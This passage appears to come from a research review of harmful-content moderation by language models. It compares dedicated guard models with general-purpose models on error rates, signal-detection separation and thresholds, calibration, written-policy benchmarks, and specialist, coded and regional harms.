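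Fine-tuning can also change how a model acts with little effect on its internal harm signal. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The model began to comply with new harmful requests, but its harm scores for those requests barely changed. Guard training uses far more data and teaches the model to give a verdict rather than comply, so it could change the signal more.

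Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on the hidden states of guard models, and its average F1 was 87.6 on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and 87.1 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. On the general-purpose models that those guards were built from, it was 86.7 and 86.3, respectively. Guard training raised SIREN's average F1 by less than one point. There may have been little room for improvement, because SIREN scores between 85.6 and 87.6 on all of these models, whatever their size, and inconsistent labels in the benchmarks may limit any classifier to about that level.

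## Whether guard training adds knowledge or moves the threshold

SIREN detected harm almost as well from the hidden states of general-purpose models as from those of the guards built on them, but a guard and a general-purpose model often give different verdicts on the same text. Guard training may have barely changed how the model represents harm and only moved the decision threshold. Testing this requires measuring false alarms and misses separately, because an F1 score combines them.

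### Errors in opposite directions

Hu's benchmark Safety-Flag measures both errors for ten moderators on the same items. It takes about 200 items, half harmful and half harmless, from each of seven datasets:

- BeaverTails, with requests and replies
- XSTest, with harmless questions that sound dangerous
- WildGuard, with disguised requests (the guard of the same name comes from the same team)
- Aegis, with ordinary requests to chatbots
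- ToxiChat, with offensive dialogue from Reddit
- ToxiGen, with statements about social groups
- Ethics, with everyday moral judgments

Each item keeps the label from its dataset. Many of the items are borderline, unlike the clear-cut requests that Waibl and colleagues used in BELLS-O, so each moderator's errors show where it sets its threshold for flagging content.

The six general-purpose models, all instruction-tuned, differ widely in how readily they flag content. Llama 3.1 8B flags 85% of harmless items and misses 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo 2 7B flags 10% and misses 54%. For example, Llama flags a person's account of how hard and how freeing it was to come out to their parents, and OLMo passes a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools.

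Hu scored the four guards on six of the datasets and left out Ethics, since guards aren't built to judge everyday morality. On average, the general-purpose models have a false-alarm rate of 0.329 and a miss rate of 0.182. Llama Guard 3 has rates of 0.048 and 0.345, so it raises far fewer false alarms but misses nearly twice as much. WildGuard does better than the general-purpose average on both, at 0.131 and 0.109.

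### Separation and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, offers a way to split these error rates into two parts. Suppose a moderator's harm scores form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for harmless items and one for harmful items. The moderator flags everything above its threshold. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

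The hit rate is 1 minus the miss rate, and z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The distance between the centres of the two curves is d′. Laubrock also used d′ to measure how well models tell human from AI writing. The position of the threshold is c, which is negative for a moderator that flags readily and positive for one that flags sparingly.

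Hu reports error rates but not d′ or c, so the values here come from putting the published rates into the formulas. Gemma 2 9B has a hit rate of 0.925 and a false-alarm rate of 0.272:

d′ = 1.44 − (−0.61) = 2.05 and c = −½ (1.44 − 0.61) = −0.42

Llama Guard 3 has a hit rate of 0.655 and a false-alarm rate of 0.048:

d′ = 0.40 − (−1.66) = 2.06 and c = −½ (0.40 − 1.66) = +0.63

By this measure, a general-purpose model and a guard with very different errors separate harmful from harmless text equally well. Only their thresholds differ.

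Gemma's rates are averages over seven datasets and Llama Guard's are averages over six, which could distort the comparison. The table therefore uses only the six shared datasets, and the general-purpose models' averages are recalculated from Hu's rates for each dataset.

| Moderator | Kind | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | Guard | 0.131 | 0.109 | 2.35 | −0.06 |
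| Qwen2.5 32B | General | 0.202 | 0.087 | 2.20 | −0.26 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard | 0.048 | 0.345 | 2.06 | +0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | General | 0.275 | 0.077 | 2.03 | −0.42 |
| Aegis 7B | Guard | 0.187 | 0.167 | 1.86 | −0.04 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Guard | 0.038 | 0.502 | 1.77 | +0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | General | 0.157 | 0.227 | 1.76 | +0.13 |
| Mistral 7B | General | 0.398 | 0.108 | 1.49 | −0.49 |
| OLMo 2 7B | General | 0.110 | 0.500 | 1.23 | +0.61 |
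| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 0.823 | 0.090 | 0.41 | −1.13 |

With about 600 harmful and 600 harmless items, most of these d′ values have a standard error of roughly 0.1. The gap between Gemma and Llama Guard 3 is therefore negligible, but WildGuard's lead of about 0.3 over Gemma is probably real. If WildGuard lowered its threshold until it raised as many false alarms as Gemma, it would miss about 4% of harmful items, compared with Gemma's 8%, so the threshold doesn't explain the whole difference between them. But some of WildGuard's lead may come from familiarity, because its training data overlap with the dataset that shares its name.

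These values are rough because real scores may not form two bell curves, and because averaging across datasets lowers d′ for any model whose threshold shifts from one dataset to the next. Mistral, for example, flags 22% of the harmless items in BeaverTails and 65% of those in Aegis. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm, so many of its misses may come from this narrow policy rather than poor recognition.

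### Llama 3.1 and the guard made from it

The best evidence that guard training adds knowledge seems to be at the bottom of the table, where Llama Guard 3 has a d′ of 2.06 and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 has 0.41. The comparison isn't exact, because Meta built the guard from Llama 3.1's base model rather than the instruction-tuned version, but the gap is very large.

Much of it seems to come from which letter Hu assigned to each answer. In the standard prompt, option A means "flag" and option B means "do not flag". When Hu swapped the letters, Llama 3.1's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%, while its miss rate rose only from 0% to 3%. On the WildGuard dataset, the swap reduced both errors and raised d′ from about 0.3 to 1.5. The model seems to have been strongly biased toward answering "A", which hid most of its ability to tell text that should be flagged from text that should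 not.

Results from another model built on Llama 3.1 8B support the same conclusion. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B to reason step by step, not to moderate. Across all seven datasets, its false-alarm rate is 0.165 and its miss rate is 0.208, which gives a d′ of about 1.8, compared with 0.4 for the ordinary Llama assistant. Training for a different purpose therefore closed most of the gap in d′ between the ordinary assistant and Llama Guard 3.

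### When a different threshold is the right one

If two moderators have the same d′, which one is better depends on the job. Hu compares them by expected cost:

R = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of content that is harmful, and λ is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. If 5% of content is harmful and both errors are equally bad (π = 0.05, λ = 1), Gemma's weighted error is 0.95 × 0.272 + 0.05 × 0.075 = 0.26, and Llama Guard 3's is 0.06. If half of the content is harmful and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm (π = 0.5, λ = 10), Gemma's is 0.51 and Llama Guard 3's is 1.75.

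Guard training that only moves the threshold can still be very useful. But an operator with access to a general-purpose model's scores could move its threshold without training.

### Confidence

Thresholds work on scores, and it's natural to read a score of 0.95 as a 95% chance that the text is harmful. A moderator is well calibrated if that reading is correct. The usual measure sorts verdicts into bins by the model's confidence in them:

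calibration error = sum over bins of (share of items in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a moderator gives 100 verdicts. On 80 of them, its average confidence is 0.95 and 80% are right. On the other 20, its average confidence is 0.60 and 55% are right. Its calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by the group's share of the verdicts, or 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.13.

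All six of Hu's general-purpose models are overconfident. Their average calibration error is 0.205, compared with about 0.13 for the guards on datasets that don't overlap with the guards' training data. A single-number adjustment can remove most of this difference, so it doesn't show that guards have a better grasp of harm.

The method is called temperature scaling. Before computing the probability, it divides the model's raw scores for the two answers by a constant T:

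P(unsafe) = e^(u/T) / (e^(u/T) + e^(s/T))

Here u and s are the raw scores for "unsafe" and "safe". If u is 4 higher than s, the model's confidence without scaling is 0.98. With T = 6.2, the average value that Hu fitted for Gemma, it drops to 0.66. The verdict is still "unsafe", because dividing both scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger. It doesn't change how the model ranks texts by harmfulness either, so an operator who had been flagging texts above 0.90 could flag the same ones by lowering the threshold to 0.59.

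Hu fitted T on half of the items and tested it on the other half. Calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, to between 0.035 and 0.118, which is below the guards' average, but each model still made the same errors. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that guard training taught a model about harm. OLMo had the second-lowest calibration error of the six models when Hu pooled all the items, but it missed more than half of the harmful ones.

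The order of the items by confidence matters more in practice. If people review the half of the items that Gemma is least confident about, the error rate on the rest drops from 17.3% to 8.4%. For OLMo, it drops only from 32.2% to 24.7%. Temperature scaling can't improve either result.

Guards are often badly calibrated too. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine guards on public datasets of requests and replies in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. Even the lowest average calibration errors were 14.4% for requests and 11.4% for replies. Temperature scaling helped much less than in Hu's test, perhaps because Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on XSTest and applied it to the other datasets. Llama Guard 3's average error on requests stayed at 16.1%.

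They also tried a method that does move the threshold. Contextual calibration divides the guard's "safe" and "unsafe" probabilities for each text by the ones it gives a blank message. Llama Guard 3 gives a blank message a 9.5% chance of being unsafe, so after the correction it flags any text to which it originally gave a higher chance than that. The method reduced the average error on requests for five of the six guards tested, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

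### Stricter and looser rules

If a guard's scores ranked texts by how harmful they are, a platform could make its rules stricter or looser just by moving the threshold. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,000 requests and 2,000 replies that annotators had graded as benign, low, moderate, high or extreme in severity. Strict rules allow only benign items, moderate rules also allow low severity, and loose rules allow moderate severity as well. For each set of rules, the team used separate validation items to choose a new threshold for every guard. They gave general-purpose models the written rules instead. The table gives F1 on requests.

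| Moderator | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, new thresholds | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| WildGuard 7B, new thresholds | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, new thresholds | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5, written rules | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| Doubao 1.8, written rules | 78.1 | 79.9 | 73.8 |
| FlexGuard, new thresholds | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

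Looser rules lower a moderator's F1 even if its error rates stay the same, because fewer items count as violations. Half of the items here are benign and the other four grades are equally common, so violations make up 50% of the items under strict rules, 37.5% under moderate rules and 25% under loose ones. A moderator that always caught 80% of violations and flagged 20% of everything else would have F1 scores of 80, 75 and 67. Qwen3Guard's fall from 83 to 67, which Ding and colleagues take as a sign that it is brittle, follows almost the same pattern.

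Comparisons within a column don't have this problem. Qwen3Guard beats GPT-5 by 12 points under strict rules but loses to it by 4 points under loose ones. Its score apparently separates harmless requests from mildly harmful ones well, but moderate harm from severe harm less well. That would make sense for a guard trained mainly on "safe" and "unsafe" labels, which don't record how harmful an unsafe text is.

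Ding and colleagues built their own guard, FlexGuard, by training Qwen3-8B on severity scores from 0 to 100, which a larger model had assigned using written criteria. When they trained the same model on "safe" and "unsafe" labels alone, its average F1 on requests was 64.3, compared with 81.8 for the full method. Moving the threshold couldn't close that gap, so the model must have learned a finer scale, or how to use one, from the severity scores. However, those scores followed the same criteria as the benchmark's labels, so FlexGuard had already been trained on this particular scale.

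### Rules that contradict common sense

Lowering the threshold makes a moderator stricter about everything, but many real policies are strict about some kinds of content and lenient about others. A policy may allow crude insults and forbid polite stereotypes, for example. If a model's scores follow ordinary ideas of harm, no threshold can enforce that policy, so the moderator has to read the policy's rules and apply them.

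*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,000 texts and four sets of rules, one each for a news livestream, an esports chat, a shopping site and a coding forum. Anything the rules don't forbid is allowed. The shopping site forbids insults in general, whereas the esports chat forbids only a few things, such as sexist insults and hatred of a religion. The coding forum forbids hatred of any group, stereotypes about gender or nationality, and insults about people's looks. The table gives F1 for five general-purpose models.

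| Model | News | Esports | Shopping | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.43 |

Dong and colleagues think safety training makes the models react to offensive words even where the rules allow them. GPT-4.1's precision, for example, was 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules. Part of such gaps must come from differences in the number of violations under each set of rules, because general insults are the most common offence in the dataset and only the shopping rules forbid them all.

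All five models do equally well under the shopping rules, which are close to ordinary manners, but under the esports rules the two weaker models fall more than 0.1 behind the other three. Following an unusual policy therefore seems to take an ability that recognising rudeness doesn't. For example, one text mocked a millennial for being unable to deal with people in person. The esports rules allow prejudice about age, so Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the text, but DeepSeek-R1 flagged it as prejudice.

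Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the average F1 of six models from 0.58 to 0.61, with the largest gain, 0.07, under the coding rules. Letting the model reason first raised DeepSeek V3.1's score from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55. One weakness of this benchmark is that three models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, chose the labels, and people decided only the cases in which all three disagreed. The team also did not test any guard models.

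### Guards with a written policy

Guards have trouble with written rules unless their training included such rules. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduces DynaBench, a test of 543 conversations between users and a company's chatbot, each with a policy of up to 91 rules. A policy might forbid discounts, or require the chatbot to transfer a customer who has asked for a representative four times. The table compares F1 on DynaBench with the average F1 over six ordinary safety benchmarks.

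| Model | Kind | Safety benchmarks | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | General | 68.8 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | General | 76.9 | 70.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard | 72.1 | 13.1 |
| WildGuard | Guard | 80.0 | 20.9 |
| DynaGuard-8B | Guard trained on written policies | 81.1 | 73.1 |

The low guard scores suggest that ordinary guard training teaches a model one policy and not how to apply others. They don't show that guards fail to recognise harm, since most of these rules don't concern harm.

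Hoover and colleagues also trained the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B on different data and compared the results. This experiment bears directly on what guard training adds.

| Training data | F1 on WildGuard's test set | F1 on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Safety examples | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Written policies, no safety categories | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Both, with twice as many examples | 74.5 | 71.8 |

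Training on safety examples raised the score on harmful content by 38.6 points. Training on business rules, without any safety categories, raised it by 27.0, about 70% as much. The model can't have learned much about violence or self-harm from rules about refunds. It probably learned to check a conversation against a rule and give a definite verdict, which let it apply its existing knowledge of harm. The remaining 11.6 points could come from new knowledge of harm, or from familiarity with the labels, since some of the safety examples came from WildGuard's training set. Part of each gain may also come from a change of threshold, which F1 can't isolate.

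A guard can do well on such a test without relying closely on the rules. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that violated a policy and deleted only the violated rule, so the correct verdict became "safe". The instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%. DynaGuard apparently flags many texts because they resemble violations it has seen, even when no rule prohibits them.

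Reordering the rules also affected the verdicts, much as moving the question had affected Llama 2's. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while Qwen3-4B's barely changed when it reasoned first. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning weakened the guard's ability to reason about policies. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because they didn't test Qwen3-8B, the model DynaGuard was fine-tuned from. Qwen3-4B also had a much lower F1 with the full policy (26.9, against 56.6 for DynaGuard), so the two probably started with different sets of flagged conversations. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports a similar weakness in image moderation, where existing models often recognise risky content but don't reliably follow a changed policy.

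### One platform's policy

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared Llama Guard 4 with Llama 4 Scout, and Mistral's guard Shieldstral with the general-purpose model it came from. They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, many with images, and gave each model Bluesky's policy of about 3,000 words.

| Model | Kind | Random posts flagged | Violations caught among them |
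|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | General | 6.7% | 83% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard | 7.5% | 50% |
| Mistral | General | 9.7% | 88% |
| Shieldstral | Guard | 34.2% | 96% |

Llama Guard 4 flagged more posts than Llama 4 and caught fewer violations, so its threshold can't be the whole problem. Only 2.7% of the random posts broke the rules, which makes these rates imprecise. But the result was similar for 1,000 unmoderated posts that closely resembled ones Bluesky had acted on. About 35% of those 1,000 posts broke the rules, and d′ works out at about 2.1 for Llama 4 and 1.1 for the guard. The two models aren't a perfect match. Llama Guard 4 is smaller and comes from a pretrained version of Scout, not the assistant, according to *AprielGuard* (2025), a report on another guard model. Meta also built the guard for chatbot conversations rather than social media posts.

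Shieldstral's developers trained it to accept different policies, and its errors seem to come more from its threshold. It caught slightly more violations than Mistral but flagged over three times as many posts. On the posts that resembled moderated ones, it was also somewhat worse at telling violations from acceptable posts, with a d′ of about 1.8 compared with about 2.1 for Mistral.

Changing the policy's wording moved the general-purpose models' thresholds without any training. When Majumdar and colleagues gave these models only the names and short descriptions of Bluesky's categories, the models flagged far more random posts than the human annotators did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rate and improved F1 by up to 25%. Llama Guard 4 also improved when given Bluesky's policy in place of its own. It flagged 4.5% of posts from verified organisations instead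 of 15.3%, and caught 50% of the violations among random posts instead of 42%.

Some disagreements under a written policy have no clear answer. When two of the general-purpose models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, labeled the same post differently, two of the researchers independently judged which label was better. The researchers' agreement with each other was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

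## Harms that common sense does not cover

If general-purpose models match guard models because recognising harm is mostly common sense, they should do worse than guard models where common sense isn't enough, such as in cases involving specialist rules, local customs or coded language. A fair test would use the same items and written rules for both kinds of model, and include everyday harms for comparison. Hardly any study does all of this, but several do part of it.

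### What a moderator has to know

If a man writes to his former girlfriend, "I'll be outside your office at six, and you'll wish you'd answered my calls," a moderator can recognise the threat using only what any adult knows about how people talk when they want to frighten someone.

Suppose banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and the law forbids customers to split a deposit to avoid the report. A customer with $27,000 in cash asks a bank's chatbot whether they could deposit $9,000 on each of three days. The question sounds polite and practical. The moderator has to know about the limit and know that splitting a deposit to avoid the report is an offence, even if the customer earned the money honestly. It also has to consider the customer's purpose, because a shopkeeper who deposits each day's takings breaks no rule.

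Recognizing coded slurs takes a different kind of knowledge. Suppose members of a forum start calling an ethnic minority "umbrellas", and one of them posts, "Two more umbrellas moved in next door." A careful reader might guess from "moved in" that the word refers to people, but couldn't tell from the post alone which people it means or that it is an insult. A moderator has to know the code already or see enough other posts to work it out, and the code may be newer than the model's training data.

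### Finance, medicine and law

*ExpGuard* presents a guard model for specialist harms. Its developers collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful prompts around them. One prompt asks for ways to "obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's counted value to allow for risk, so hiding one makes the asset look better than it is. The developers then trained Qwen2.5 7B on these examples and on general safety data. The table gives results on their test set, with error rates for prompts only.

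| Guard | F1 on prompts | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | F1 on replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 10.5% | 2.4% | 92.7 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 24.7% | 3.2% | 77.4 |
| Aegis Guard (defensive version) | 82.9 | 21.9% | 6.7% | 87.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 71.1 | 41.8% | 9.3% | 84.2 |

When both guards' thresholds are set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, ExpGuard catches 86.2% of the harmful ones and WildGuard catches 67.0%, so adjusting WildGuard's threshold would not close the gap. Most of ExpGuard's lead comes from the specialist examples in its training data, since its score on prompts fell to 85.3 when the developers left them out. On replies, leaving them out lowered the score only from 92.7 to 92.0, which is less than the variation between training runs. General safety data was enough to train ExpGuard to judge specialist replies, perhaps because a reply that complies with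 a harmful request shows the harm more clearly than the request does.

The developers compared ExpGuard only with other guards and moderation services, so their result shows that other guards lack something ExpGuard has, but not that a strong general-purpose model lacks it. There is some evidence that general-purpose models have it too. Three of them (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max) had labelled the test items by majority vote, and bankers then checked the financial ones. The bankers' labels agreed closely with the models' (kappa of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for replies). If the developers had included this panel of models in the comparison, it would presumably have done very well on the financial items.

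The bankers saw the models' label before choosing their own, which may have swayed them. Nobody with medical or legal expertise checked the rest. The three models all chose the same category for only about half of the newly generated medical prompts, compared with three quarters in finance.

Many of the prompts may also require less expertise than they seem to. Someone who doesn't know what "haircut" means in finance can still tell from the word "obscure" in the same prompt that the user wants to hide something. Other harmful prompts contain words such as "evade" and "manipulate", while the harmless ones ask, for example, how to classify a bond in financial statements.

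Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did test large general-purpose models in *FinGuard*, on rules instead of jargon. They used 3,120 documents from Chinese financial regulators to build a benchmark of 1,020 queries with replies, which three financial experts labelled. For each harmful query they generated, they wrote a harmless one with similar wording. For example, they paired "How to fabricate financial statements" with "How to identify fabricated financial statements".

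| | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | FinGuard, 8 billion parameters | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on queries | 78.7 | 90.2 | 84.3 |
| F1 on replies | 64.1 | 85.4 | 47.2 |

Qwen3.5 was the best general-purpose model, ahead of GPT-5.1. The last column is calculated from the share of violations, which is 72.9% among queries and 30.9% among replies. Because violations are so common among queries, a moderator that flagged every query would beat Qwen3.5, so Qwen3.5's low score there may mean only that its threshold for flagging was too high. The 21-point gap on replies is better evidence that it lacked a skill or some knowledge. FinGuard had also trained on almost 500,000 examples from the same process that produced the test items, so it had learned what these particular violations tend to look like.

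These results seem to conflict with the finding that bankers agreed with general-purpose models. One likely reason is that many of ExpGuard's prompts are easy to recognise from their harmful wording, whereas a long reply about finance can break a rule without sounding suspicious. Voting may also help. When Dou and colleagues labelled their training data, a panel of Qwen models scored above 0.95 against human labels, though on only 50 examples.

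### Rules from many fields

In *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took more than 1,000 rules from over 150 real policies, including platform guidelines, guidance from bar associations and the EU AI Act. They generated over 100,000 items that break or follow these rules and tested 19 moderators on them. One that ran on GPT-4o had the highest F1 on social media. The table compares it with IBM's Granite Guardian 3B, a guard model that came first in finance, law and education.

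| Field | GPT-4o moderator: F1 | GPT-4o moderator: recall | Granite Guardian: F1 | Granite Guardian: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media messages | 76.8 | 78.1% | 71.1 | 81.6% |
| Finance | 85.9 | 75.6% | 90.4 | 86.0% |
| Law | 71.0 | 55.7% | 80.2 | 74.3% |
| Education | 62.9 | 51.7% | 80.0 | 84.4% |

In law, the GPT-4o moderator seems to have lost because of its threshold, although the overall pattern appears to fit the common-sense view that a general-purpose model will do better on everyday content and worse on specialist rules. Kang and colleagues generated harmful and harmless items in pairs. If the two are equally common, the scores imply that the GPT-4o moderator flagged about 1% of harmless legal items and Granite Guardian about 11%. The corresponding d′ is roughly 2.4 for the GPT-4o moderator and 1.9 for Granite Guardian, so the GPT-4o moderator was better at separating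 harmful items from harmless ones. The same calculation favours GPT-4o in finance, but in education it favours Granite Guardian by about 1.6 to 1.2.

The EU AI Act was hard for every moderator. The best scored 67.9, barely above the 66.7 from flagging everything. Even within social media, some rules are much less intuitive than others. Under Instagram's rules, the 19 moderators had an average F1 of 0.715 on hate speech but only 0.273 on misrepresenting one's identity.

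Specialist training doesn't guarantee that a model will handle specialist harms well. *TRIDENT* (2025) measured how models respond to harmful requests in finance, medicine and law. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused them reliably, while several models built for law or finance were among the least safe. However, refusals are only indirect evidence of how well a model moderates content.

### Separating knowledge from practice

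A specialist guard model gets both extra knowledge and extra practice at the task, and either could explain its lead over a general-purpose model. *Chinese Harm-Bench* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) partly separates the two. The benchmark has 6,000 Chinese texts, divided equally among gambling, pornography, abuse, fraud, illicit advertising and harmless text. The harmful texts come from the violation records of a large Chinese social platform. While checking the labels, professional annotators wrote down rules for identifying each kind of violation.

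The team prompted the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B with and without these rules. They also trained two versions of it, each on 3,000 synthetic texts per category. GPT-4o wrote the texts with the rules for one version and without them for the other. Both trained models had the rules in their prompts, so they differed only in their training texts. The table gives F1 for each kind of violation and the average over all six categories.

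| Model | Abuse | Pornography | Gambling | Fraud | Illicit ads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no rules | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, rules in prompt | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on texts written without rules | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on texts written with rules | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
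| GPT-4o, no rules | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, rules in prompt | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1, no rules | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1, rules in prompt | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Putting the rules in the prompt raised the small model's average by 0.05. Training on texts written without the rules added another 0.11, and training on texts written with the rules instead added a further 0.20. The knowledge in the training texts therefore raised the average more than practice alone did, and the small model gained little from rules in the prompt until it had trained on examples of them.

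Nearly all of that last gain came from gambling, fraud and illicit advertising, where scores rose by 0.26 to 0.47. Scores for abuse and pornography rose by only 0.03 and 0.06. This fits the common-sense view well, because most people can recognise an insult, but recognising a disguised gambling advertisement takes some familiarity with how such advertisements are written on that platform.

The large general-purpose models followed a similar pattern. Without rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 beat the best version of the small model on abuse and pornography but were well behind on fraud and illicit advertising. With the rules in their prompts, they roughly matched it on advertising, slightly passed it on average, and remained clearly weak only on fraud. Other large models did worse. With the rules, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.72 and o3-mini 0.57.

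The rules probably helped more here than they would in practice. The annotators wrote them while reading the pool of texts that supplied the benchmark, and added or changed a rule whenever a violation matched no existing rule. As a result, the rules describe the test items unusually well. Texts that follow the rules also look more like the test items, and some of the 0.20 may come from that resemblance. Finally, the harmless texts are chatbot answers, which are much easier to tell apart from violations than ordinary posts would be.

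### Coded language

The Chinese benchmark also includes attempts to evade filters, such as an abusive post that replaces the word for "mother" with a similar-sounding word for "piano". *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tests how well several general-purpose models spot codes in Chinese online reviews, such as the one in its title. These codes don't necessarily hide anything harmful, but moderators have to see through the same kind of disguise. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recall but lower precision, while DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest F1.

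General-purpose models often misread extremist slang. In one example from *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025), the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B translated a post from Incels, a misogynist forum, and took "roping", the forum's word for suicide, to mean forming romantic relationships. A moderator that made this mistake could approve a post about suicide as harmless.

De Kock and colleagues also tested seven instruction-tuned models on words from Incels and from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The models had to classify each word as part of the group's slang or not, and experts supplied the correct answers. Llama 3.3 did best, with an F1 of 80.0 on Incels and 64.4 on Stormfront. Many Incels terms share an ending such as "-cel" or "-maxx", which makes them easy to spot. Without the terms built from such common parts, the best score on Incels was 71.0.

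The researchers then asked Llama 3.3 to define the terms. When the prompt only explained what in-group language is, 44.7% of its definitions of Incels terms were correct. That share rose to 90.3% with fuller instructions and ten posts that used the term, so the model could usually work out the meaning from context. But a moderator often sees only one post, and a single example hardly helped with Incels terms. For Stormfront terms, the share reached only 73.5% even with ten posts, probably because that forum uses more acronyms and symbols, which context doesn't explain.

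De Kock and colleagues suspect that these gaps exist because developers remove toxic text from pretraining data. To test whether more of this text would help, they continued pretraining a small social media model on about 18 million unlabelled posts from the two forums, then fine-tuned it to rate how radical a text is. Its macro-F1 was 60.0, compared with 56.4 without the extra posts. This result agrees with Longpre and colleagues' filtering experiment. It also means that pretraining can still provide some knowledge that most adults lack.

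A prompt can also explain how codes work in general, without listing their meanings. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) classified the ways people disguise words and put this classification in the prompts of three language models. The classification helped all three models more than any of four existing ones did on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. *Cracking the Code* (2025) does something similar for implicit hate speech, using six types of coding, and notes that explicit hate is already easy to detect. This approach could help with codes that nobody has recorded yet, although a model that recognizes a disguised word may still not know what it stands for. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) describes terms that look neutral but have hateful meanings, which give a model less reason to suspect a code.

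### Local knowledge and whose common sense

In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) trained Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 prompts from Taiwan. On 665 new prompts, its F1 rose from 0.676 to 0.965. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.654 to 0.970, so the training did more than move the classification threshold.

The original guard had missed 44% of the harmful prompts. About 69% of the missed prompts were mock questions in a style common on Taiwanese gossip forums. In one, the writer remarks that gay people can marry now and asks how many years they will take to die out. Others use vulgar words from Taiwanese Hokkien, written in Chinese characters that match only the sound.

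It's less clear how much the guard learned about Taiwan. The team drew its harmless examples from prompts with low toxicity scores, so the test contains few harmless prompts that look harmful. A language model also wrote almost half of the harmful examples in the dataset, and the training and test prompts came from the same pool. A version trained on 1,078 prompts, none of them synthetic, still reached an F1 of 0.956. That few prompts can't contain much of Taiwan's slang, so the training probably helped the model use what it already knew, or taught it what these annotators count as harmful. The full version also did better than the original model on the English-language ToxicChat, with an F1 of 0.645 against 0.538, which knowledge of Taiwan can't explain.

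Chu and colleagues tested no general-purpose models, so we can't tell whether such a model would have recognised the mock questions. People outside Taiwan would probably see the hostility in the question about gay people dying out.

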